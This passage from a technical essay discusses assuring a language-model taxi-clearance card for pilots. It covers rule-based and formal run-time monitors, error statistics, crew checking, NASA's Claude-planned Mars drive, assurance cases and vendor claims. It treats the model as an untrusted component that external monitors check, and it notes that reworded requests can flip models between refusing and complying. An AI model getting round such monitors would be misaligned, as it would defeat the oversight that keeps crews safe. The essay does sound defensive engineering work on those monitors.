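
Here α is the highest risk of accepting a wrong output, β is the share of cases in which the system may fail to give a useful output, and δ measures how different the evidence for the two instructions is, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). If δ is 0.90 and the system withholds no more than 5% of the cards, then for at least one of the two instructions the risk of accepting a wrong card is at least 5%. To bring that risk below 5%, the maker must withhold more cards or add better evidence, such as a clear recording of the readback.

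### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What it can cover | Independence from the model | Delay | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based code | Errors that break a stated rule, such as a disconnected route | High, except where both use the same input | Short and predictable | Yes, as conventional software |
| Formal monitor | Precisely stated rules, including rules about timing and the order of events | High, except where both use the same input | Short and predictable | Yes, with proofs for parts of the work |
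| Classifier guardrail | Kinds of error that resemble its training examples | Partial; it may share data or inputs with the model | Usually short | With difficulty; it needs learning assurance of its own |
| Second language model | Meaning and tone, including unusual phrasing | Often weak | Can be as long as the first model's | With about as much difficulty as the first model |

Rule-based code and formal monitors overlap, but engineers write formal monitors in a language with a precise mathematical meaning. NASA uses one such language, Copilot, to write monitors for experimental vehicles. An engineer could write a Copilot rule that removes the taxi card as soon as the controller calls again. A compiler then turns the rule into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops.

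Engineers still have to show that the C code does what the rule requires. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves this for each monitor. The tool also found several bugs in Copilot. One bug made a function in the generated code return 1 instead of 0 for an input of zero. The proof does not show that the engineer chose the right rule or that the monitor's input is correct.

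Classifier guardrails can detect problems that are hard to express as rules, such as a remark that implies false certainty. However, their confidence scores need care, because *GURU* notes that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data changes, which is when an independent check matters most. On the taxi card, an unfamiliar accent could both cause a wrong transcript and make the guardrail's confidence score unreliable.

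A second language model can handle more varied wording. *SCOPE* (2026), a system for checking pilots' readbacks, gives two examples in which its language model was right and its other component, a plug-in model, was wrong. In one, a pilot read back heading 330 as "30" and added a digit to the callsign, and the plug-in model accepted it. In the other, the plug-in model rejected a correct readback that was worded differently. These examples were selected, so they don't give an error rate. Code that compares the heading and callsign slots would also have caught the errors in the first readback.

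Using two copies of the same model would add little protection. *GURU* reports that in the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls, the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. A different model may avoid some of the same mistakes, but both models would still receive the same transcript. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026) accepts that checks by the same or another language model may improve consistency, but doesn't treat them as equivalent to a programmed validator. The paper also distinguishes checks that only influence a choice from checks that can reject it. A second model that only comments on a card belongs in the first group.

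The taxi card should use rules for the clearance and a formal monitor for removing old cards. A second language model could help engineers find suspicious recordings after a flight, when delay matters less and people can review its answers. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), current systems built on foundation models often have several layers of checks but lack certified operating regions and verified fallbacks. Adding more classifiers to the taxi card would not provide a certified operating region or a verified fallback.

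### Combining the model's errors with the checker's

If the model makes an error in one message in 100, then 10,000 messages contain 100 errors. A checker that misses 5% of them lets five through, while one that misses half lets 50 through. For the table, we assume that the checker also rejects 2% of correct cards.

| Result for 10,000 cards | Checker misses 5% of errors | Checker misses half of errors |
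|---|---|---|
| Wrong cards shown | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong cards withheld | 95 | 50 |
| Correct cards withheld | 198 | 198 |
| Share of withheld cards that were correct | 68% | 80% |

The same checker could produce both miss rates. Suppose Alpha meets Bravo and three of the airport's other 18 taxiways. If engineers test the map check by replacing Bravo with one of those 18 at random, the check will catch 15 of the 18 possible replacements, or 83%. If the model in operation mostly confuses runways 27L and 27R, the same check may catch none of those errors. The maker must therefore measure the checker's miss rate on errors the model actually makes.

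This reduces how much testing a checker can save. If a checker misses 5% of errors, the model could make one error in 20,000 cards and only one wrong card in 400,000 would get through. Ruling out a higher error rate for the model would take only 60,000 clean trials instead of 1.2 million. But to show with 95% confidence that the checker misses no more than 5% of errors, it would have to catch at least 59 real errors without missing any. At one error in 20,000 cards, collecting 59 would take about 1.2 million cards, so the checker would save no testing.

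Rules can avoid this problem for some errors. If the code rejects every card whose runway differs from the one in the transcript, engineers can verify that rule directly instead of estimating its miss rate. The remaining uncertainty is whether the transcript is correct. Wan and colleagues similarly conclude that with any deterministic checker, all the statistical risk lies in estimating the true situation.

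The distinction also matters when the maker replaces the model. ASTM's standard is meant to let designers upgrade the complex function without reopening much of the approval. A verified rule still works with a new model, but a 5% miss rate measured on the old model's errors may no longer hold, because the new model may make different mistakes.

### False alarms and the crew's trust

At a false-alarm rate of 2% and four cards per flight, about one flight in 13 would have at least one correct card withheld. Improving the model increases the share of withheld cards that are correct. If the model makes one error in 100,000 cards and the checker catches 95% of errors, the checker will withhold about 2,100 correct cards for every wrong one.

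Crews who see CLEARANCE NOT CAPTURED this often may assume the software is at fault and not ask the controller, even when the transmission was unclear. The maker could reduce this risk by recording the reason for each rejection and fixing the most common false alarms. ASTM recommends writing an acceptable false-alarm rate into the system's specification. Brat and Pai accept that a more critical monitor may justify a higher rate.

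Withholding a doubtful card is safer than displaying it with a warning. A crew that has learned to ignore the CHECK RUNWAY warning might act on the wrong runway shown beneath it. If no card appears, the crew still has to rely on the radio.

### Measuring the crew as part of the system

A maker could ask a pilot to press a button to confirm each card, but the pilot then becomes another checker, whose miss rate the maker should measure. ASTM similarly notes, in its example of the ground-collision system, that a pilot's licence doesn't fully cover human behaviour and failure modes.

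Suppose five wrong cards in 10,000 pass the automatic checks. If pilots miss 30% of wrong cards and their mistakes are independent of the checker's, 1.5 will remain on average. But the errors that pass the checker are the plausible ones, and pilots are more likely to miss those too. If they miss 80% of them, four of the five will remain, and the button will have done little to reduce errors.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it enough, could raise the miss rate further. Pilots would also get little practice at spotting errors, because if one card in 400,000 is wrong and each flight uses four, a wrong card appears only once in 100,000 flights. A simulator session with several wrong cards would make pilots more alert than usual, so the maker should plant only a few and mix them with many ordinary taxi clearances.

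Fluent wording may make an error harder to notice. The maker can test this by giving some crews the instruction HOLD SHORT 27R, where 27R is the wrong runway, and others a fluent sentence with the same error, then comparing how many in each group confirm it. The test should also vary the workload and the number of recent false alarms, since both could affect how carefully a crew checks. It needs many crews for the same reason the traffic sample needs many controllers.

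A spoken readback before the card appears is better than a button because the pilot has to recall the runway instead of recognising it on a screen. The maker can use the test results to help choose between designs and persuade the authority's specialists, but the FAA's position on crew errors still rules out using them as a multiplier to lower the calculated failure rate.

### How NASA checked a route planned by Claude

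NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a language model in a safety-minded process with much more time for checking. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned with Anthropic's model Claude. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model analysed orbital images and terrain slopes, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints.

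Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this check was meant to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

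JPL's account doesn't mention any human changes to the route, but Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, says JPL's engineers made only minor ones. Ground-level camera images, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

Claude had also criticised and revised its own waypoints, but it could not have used details that were missing from its input. The drivers had a second source of evidence, just as the taxi card's checker can use a clear readback as well as the controller's transcript. The rover also has its own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between waypoints.

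This is a good example of checking a model's proposal before acting on it, but it provides little evidence about reliability. Even if both drives count as independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 78%. The engineers could also review and simulate the whole plan before the rover moved, whereas a taxi card must be ready within seconds.

### Monitoring in service and withdrawing the card

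NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how planners use data from the December drives to understand why the rover chose one path over another. The taxi card needs similar records. Brat and Pai recommend keeping monitoring data so that engineers can diagnose failures and find early signs of trouble.

For each transmission, the maker should store the audio, both transcripts, the proposed card, the result of every check, what the crew saw and the software versions. Recording the first failed check, as *ADMITBench* does in its evaluations, would help engineers distinguish transcription problems from map or model errors.

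Reviewing a sample of displayed cards is necessary because an error that passes every check leaves no warning in the log. However, sampling detects rare errors slowly. If an airline displays 2,000 cards a day and people review one in 100, they will check 20 a day. If one card in 400,000 is wrong, they would find a wrong card about once every 55 years.

Rejections give an earlier signal. If the checker normally withholds 2% of 2,000 proposed cards a day, it rejects about 40, with random variation of roughly six either way. A day with 70 rejections would justify an investigation, even if no wrong card had reached a crew. Engineers should also track rejections by airport, runway and type of clearance, because a new taxiway layout could cause many errors at one airport without changing the airline's overall figure much. A fall in rejections also needs attention, because one of the checks may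 have stopped working.

The maker should agree on the withdrawal rules with the authority and the airline before the card enters service:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The airport map is out of date, or a file doesn't match its recorded version | Disable the card automatically until the correct version is in place |
| The rejection rate or the mix of clearances leaves its agreed range | Investigate, and disable the card for the affected airport or type of clearance if the cause could let errors through |
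| One wrong runway or missing hold-short limit reaches a crew | Suspend the card wherever the same cause could recur |
| A second such error occurs within 30 days | Withdraw the card across the fleet and reassess the safety claim |

The last rule allows for chance. At 2,000 cards a day, a system with exactly the allowed error rate of one in 400,000 has about a 14% chance of at least one wrong card in 30 days, but only a 1% chance of two or more. These figures assume that the airline finds every error. Since it probably won't, a second known error is even stronger evidence that the true rate is too high.

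Withdrawing the card is practical only if crews can taxi safely without it. The airline should keep the radio procedures and the pilots' own notes in regular use, and let crews practise with the card switched off. After a repair, the maker should repeat the tests that the change requires and run the card with its output hidden before crews use it again.

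## Assembling the assurance case and judging claims of controllability

By this stage the taxi card's maker has a hazard assessment, a verified grammar, test results, a run-time checker and a plan for monitoring the card in service. An authority still needs a reason to believe that together these make the card safe enough to use. An assurance case provides that reason through a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and includes the remaining doubts. Engineers often call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

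The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety cases can be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

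A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "every displayed card shows the runway in the transcript". Evidence is a concrete fact, such as the test record for the run-time checker. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here, the checker compares the runway on each card with the runway in the transcript, and the display accepts only cards that pass, so a card with a different runway can't appear.

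Developers sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Without the argument, a reader can't tell why a set of failed attacks should rule out a successful one.

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram. Yu and colleagues describe Goal Structuring Notation as the most widely used graphical notation. It uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. A hollow diamond under a claim means its support is unfinished.

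A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a recording of the controller saying "left" when the card showed 27R. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the labellers had seen each card before they listened to the recording, the cards might still be right, but the labels would be poor evidence of that.

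People often confuse defeaters with hazards. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) points out that some published "defeaters" are ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power. Static that hides the runway letter likewise belongs in the taxi card's hazard assessment, whereas a traffic sample that contains too little static is a defeater.

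People who write a case usually want it to succeed, so they may not look hard for defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that they search actively, by building a case for the opposite of a claim, and record the defeaters they have answered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the assumption behind it, its potential impact and the rationale for raising or dismissing it. The rationale matters most when engineers dismiss a defeater, because it lets a reviewer check their reasoning.

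### A short case for the taxi card

The top claim is that no more than one displayed card in 400,000 is wrong at the named airport and inside the operational design domain. The claim is based on the assumptions that a wrong runway is a major failure condition and that each flight uses four cards. The optional remark is switched off. All the trial results and participant numbers in the table are invented.

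| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements cover the card's hazards | A hazard assessment that six controllers and six pilots reviewed | A hazard that nobody thought of |
| 2. Every card has a permitted form | A separate program's check of all six million entries in the grammar's token table | A mismatch between the table and the model's vocabulary, which a start-up check should catch |
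| 3. Every displayed card matches the transcript | Level C verification of the checker's rules | A local phrase that the rules misinterpret |
| 4. No more than one displayed card in 400,000 differs from what the controller said | 600,000 cards from 300 days of flights with the output hidden from crews; 40 controllers; no wrong cards | Errors that cluster by controller |
| 5. Crews can taxi safely when no card appears | Simulator sessions in which 30 crews lost the card without warning | Crews that stop taking notes after months with the card |
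| 6. The system in service matches the one in the tests | File hashes, controlled part numbers and repeat tests after each change | A change outside the aircraft, such as a new controller |

Claims 2 and 3 are the strongest because they hold regardless of what the language model writes. If engineers replaced the model with one that chose runways at random, the checker would reject more cards, but those it accepted would still match the transcript. Claim 4 is the weakest because it depends on the speech recogniser, and no rule in ordinary code can establish what the controller said.

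The trial is too small, even on the most favourable reading. With no failures in 600,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is one wrong card in 200,000, twice the allowance. The maker would need another 600,000 cards without an error to bring that limit down to the allowance.

Clustering could make the result much weaker. Each of the 40 controllers supplied 15,000 cards on average. If the correlation between errors on the same controller's clearances is 0.001, the earlier formula for equivalent trials gives

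600,000 / [1 + (15,000 − 1) × 0.001] ≈ 37,500

The limit then rises to about one wrong card in 12,500. More recordings of the same people would hardly help, because as the number of cards per controller grows, the number of equivalent trials approaches the number of controllers divided by the correlation, or 40 / 0.001 = 40,000. To reach the 1.2 million needed for the claim, the maker would have to record more than 1,200 controllers or show that the correlation is well below 0.0001.

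The maker could instead narrow the claim. If these 40 people are the airport's whole team and the sample reflects each person's share of the traffic, the trial measures the team's overall error rate, and clustering by controller no longer weakens the limit. The doubt then applies only to newcomers. The airport could tell the system when a new controller is on duty. The system would then show no cards for that person's clearances until the maker had tested it on enough of their recordings. This answers one defeater, though errors could still cluster by weather or radio equipment.

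On these figures, an authority shouldn't let crews taxi with the card. The evidence would justify continuing the flights with the output hidden from crews, and perhaps showing them the cards in a debriefing, when a card that names the wrong runway can't cause anyone to cross it.

A single confidence score would hide this conclusion. An engineer who judged each of the six claims 99% likely to be true could multiply the six probabilities and report 94% confidence in the whole case. That figure would look precise even though nobody had measured its inputs, and it wouldn't show that claim 4 had missed its target. *Defeater Cards* cites research showing that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour.

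### The dispute over assurance cases for AI

Safety engineers disagree about what an assurance case for an AI system should focus on. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want it to show "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They think testing isn't enough because engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties, which is possible for conventional software but not for a large neural network. They would therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box and use something outside it to check its output.

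Prompts and fine-tuning will probably leave gaps, since a language model has a huge number of defects that are each rare. The remaining defects matter less when more of the system is conventional. A self-driving car contains plenty of ordinary engineering that can guard against errors in its neural networks. In a general-purpose assistant, the model does nearly everything, and people may find it hard even to specify a correct answer.

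The taxi card's assurance case supports Bloomfield and Rushby's position, since its two strongest claims rest on the grammar and the checker. It also shows that external checking has limits. They accept that a guard may itself need AI when the task is perception, provided that the guard differs from the main system and is demonstrably more reliable. A second speech recogniser for the readback is such a guard, so the maker would also need evidence about its errors.

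Researchers at the University of York have put more work into evidence about the trained component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide reusable argument patterns and a six-stage process that runs alongside the model's development, covering topics including requirements, data, training and verification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process calls for. Such a template prompts a team to justify choices it might otherwise leave unexplained, such as how it selected the training data.

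According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS covers offline supervised learning and always bases a model's safety requirements on performance and robustness. It would suit a speech recogniser that learns from labelled recordings, and speech recognition is where the taxi card's case most needs support. It suits a purchased language model less well, because the card's maker cannot access most of the training data. R7, on the tone of the remark, and R8, on the effect of the settings, also have no obvious place under performance or robustness, so the maker would have to write its own argument for them.

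Several of the same researchers have since proposed a whole-system argument for both narrow and general-purpose models, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). This brings them close to Bloomfield and Rushby. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much weight to give evidence from the model's development. For the taxi card, the right weight depends on the component. Evidence about the language model's training adds little because external rules can check the model, but the recogniser has no such check, so its training data matters a great deal.

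Companies that develop the most capable AI models have also adopted safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues argue that they use too little of the method behind them. Many of their cases are written just before release and rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made sound decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. Likewise, the decision to exclude runway crossings from the taxi card belongs in the card's safety case, even though no test result depends on it. Feakins and colleagues fear that cases written at the end will become "paper safety", approving a decision the company has already made.

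*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about whether safety cases will make advanced AI much safer. Writing one makes researchers state their assumptions, but arguing that a system is safe can encourage motivated reasoning, and the finished case may give false assurance. One remedy is to agree in advance on what result would defeat the case. The taxi card's maker fixed the allowance of one in 400,000 before the trial, so it can't explain away a result that fails claim 4.

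### Letting a language model write the case

Graydon and Lehman, who work on aviation safety at NASA, examined 14 publications that propose using language models to write assurance arguments, find defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Eight of the publications described a study of whether the method worked.

Some of those studies quizzed a model about assurance notations. One asked how many elements a goal structure has, which the model could have learned from online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters of 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had found, but it may have seen the published example during training. Most such examples are also much smaller than the body of evidence that ARP4754B and DO-178C require for an aircraft. Graydon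 and Lehman conclude that the studies haven't demonstrated that the idea works for full safety arguments.

They worry most about the engineers. An engineer who writes an argument has to think through the system. Supervising a model's draft is a different task, and nobody knows how well people do it. A busy engineer may be tempted to accept a fluent draft without doing that thinking. They suggest comparing language models with a cheaper alternative as well, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

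Bloomfield (2025) argues in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* that the struggle to write a case can be what makes it good. Engineers must now justify using AI to write a case, but he expects the burden of proof to shift, so that they may have to justify not using it.

Defenders of using language models to review assurance cases are right that human review has weaknesses. A presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025) argues that assurance cases can be large, informal and full of errors, and that analysing them with language models takes little effort. Experts don't apply a reliable standard either. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed two safety experts' ratings of model-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. The experts had scored each defeater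 from 0 to 2 on what was wrong, where and why.

Cohen's kappa compares their observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the two systems and three scores, kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest value understates the experts' agreement. They agreed on 42 of 75 cases (56%), but both gave the top score so often that chance alone would produce about 57% agreement. Even so, agreement on little more than half the cases is a weak basis for accepting or rejecting a defeater.

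Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers to do the scoring and reported an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. But the classifiers learned from defeaters that the experts had agreed on, so they may score more consistently than people without being better at recognising a serious flaw.

Yu and colleagues had four models review complete cases. The models found some real problems but invented others, and some of their comments were too general to be useful. People still had to refine the reviews. The taxi card's maker could reasonably ask a model for extra defeaters after its engineers had written their own list. Rejecting a useless suggestion would take a few minutes, but if the model wrote the list first, it might narrow what the engineers looked for.

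### Questions to ask about a developer's claim

Most buyers will never see a supplier's full assurance case, only a claim on a product page such as "our model is fully controllable". They can ask the supplier for the information needed to use that claim as evidence in an assurance case.

| Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which property? | Consistent tone, bounded behaviour, response to a setting, or correctness, defined so that two people would agree on what passes |
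| Which version? | A dated model with its prompt, decoding settings, software and hardware |
| Which inputs? | How the testers chose them, and how they differ from those in service |
| Who or what scored the outputs? | A program, people or another model, with the scorer's own error rate |
| How many trials and failures? | Both numbers, with refusals and missing outputs counted separately |
| Who repeated the test? | Someone outside the company, on inputs that the developer hadn't seen |

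The property comes first because success on one property is weak evidence of success on another. In the air traffic control experiment over San Francisco Bay, for example, the models handled callsigns and brevity well but scored poorly on operational correctness. The scoring method also matters. In the Changi study, GPT-5.1 did much better on the risk score than on the strict score for the same outputs.

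Questions about the inputs should cover small changes in wording and layout. Levy and Perl cite research in which such changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A supplier that tested only one phrasing of each request could report no failures for a model that fails on another phrasing. Setting the acceptable failure rate before the test, as Levy and Perl propose, lets anyone who repeats the test confirm or overturn the result.

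A test result with no failures should still be reported with the number of trials. If a system has no failures in 500 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

### OpenAI's claim of perfect schema compliance

In August 2024 OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which makes a model's answer follow a JSON schema the customer supplies. It reported that a dated version of GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's own tests of complex schemas. The claim concerned a clear property of an identifiable version, and a program could score the result. OpenAI also warned that an answer could follow the schema and still contain wrong values.

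The claim of 100% compliance has held up well for schemas that OpenAI's service supports. In tests by Geng and colleagues, every output complied when the service accepted the schema, but the service rejected most of the hard schemas. The claim therefore doesn't cover every schema a customer might write.

Perfect compliance doesn't mean the content is correct, as Verma's tests of function calls by open models showed. If the taxi card's maker had the same evidence for its own schema and version, it could use OpenAI's claim to support something like claim 2 in the case above. OpenAI's claim would not help support claim 4.

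### Amazon's "up to 99%"

Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy for Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of its cloud service for AI models. The feature turns a customer's written policy into logical rules. When a model answers a question, language models translate the answer into the same logic, and a solver tests whether it is consistent with the rules. The solver's step is mathematically sound, which is an advantage over using another model to judge the answer. But if the translation drops the word "not", the solver will check a different statement from the one in the answer.

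"Up to" makes 99% a best case, so a buyer can't infer the result for an ordinary policy. "Accuracy" also needs a definition. If 99% of the answers in a test were already correct, a checker that accepted everything would be 99% accurate and catch no errors. If the figure instead means that 99% of accepted answers are correct, one accepted answer in 100 is wrong. That error rate might be excellent for questions about a company's leave policy, but it is 4,000 times the rate allowed for the taxi card.

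The figure comes from Amazon itself. An outside trial should report each kind of error separately, because two checkers with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they underestimate a risk, as Chang and colleagues found with pilots' readbacks. A buyer of Amazon's feature would need to know the share of wrong answers it accepts, the share of correct answers it rejects, and how often it reaches no verdict, all measured on the buyer's own policy.

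### Claims from aerospace and its suppliers

In aerospace, a buyer should first find out which part of a system a claim describes. For example, CORDIS describes the DARWIN cockpit assistant as explainable, but that description applies to a rule-driven decision platform, so it is not evidence that language models in the cockpit are explainable.

Merlin Labs uses a natural-language model in flight. On a test flight, its aircraft waited for the pilot's authorisation, which is evidence that the pilot controlled the aircraft, at least on that flight. It doesn't show how often the model misunderstands an air traffic controller, or how often a pilot would authorise a plausible mistake. No aviation authority appears to have approved a language model for an operational function, so a buyer can't rely on certification as evidence of those error rates either.

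Suppliers of development tools also make claims about control. Parasoft, which sells testing tools for safety-critical software, responded to NASA's warning by arguing that language models can draft compliance evidence automatically if engineers constrain them to verifiable sources. The condition is sensible, because a model that must choose from a list of real test logs can't cite one that doesn't exist. But it can still attach a real log to a requirement that the log doesn't cover, much as the taxi card's grammar permits the wrong runway. Graydon and Lehman list the quality of evidence citations among the open research questions. To support its claim, a supplier would need to report how many citations experts checked and how many of those failed to support the requirement.
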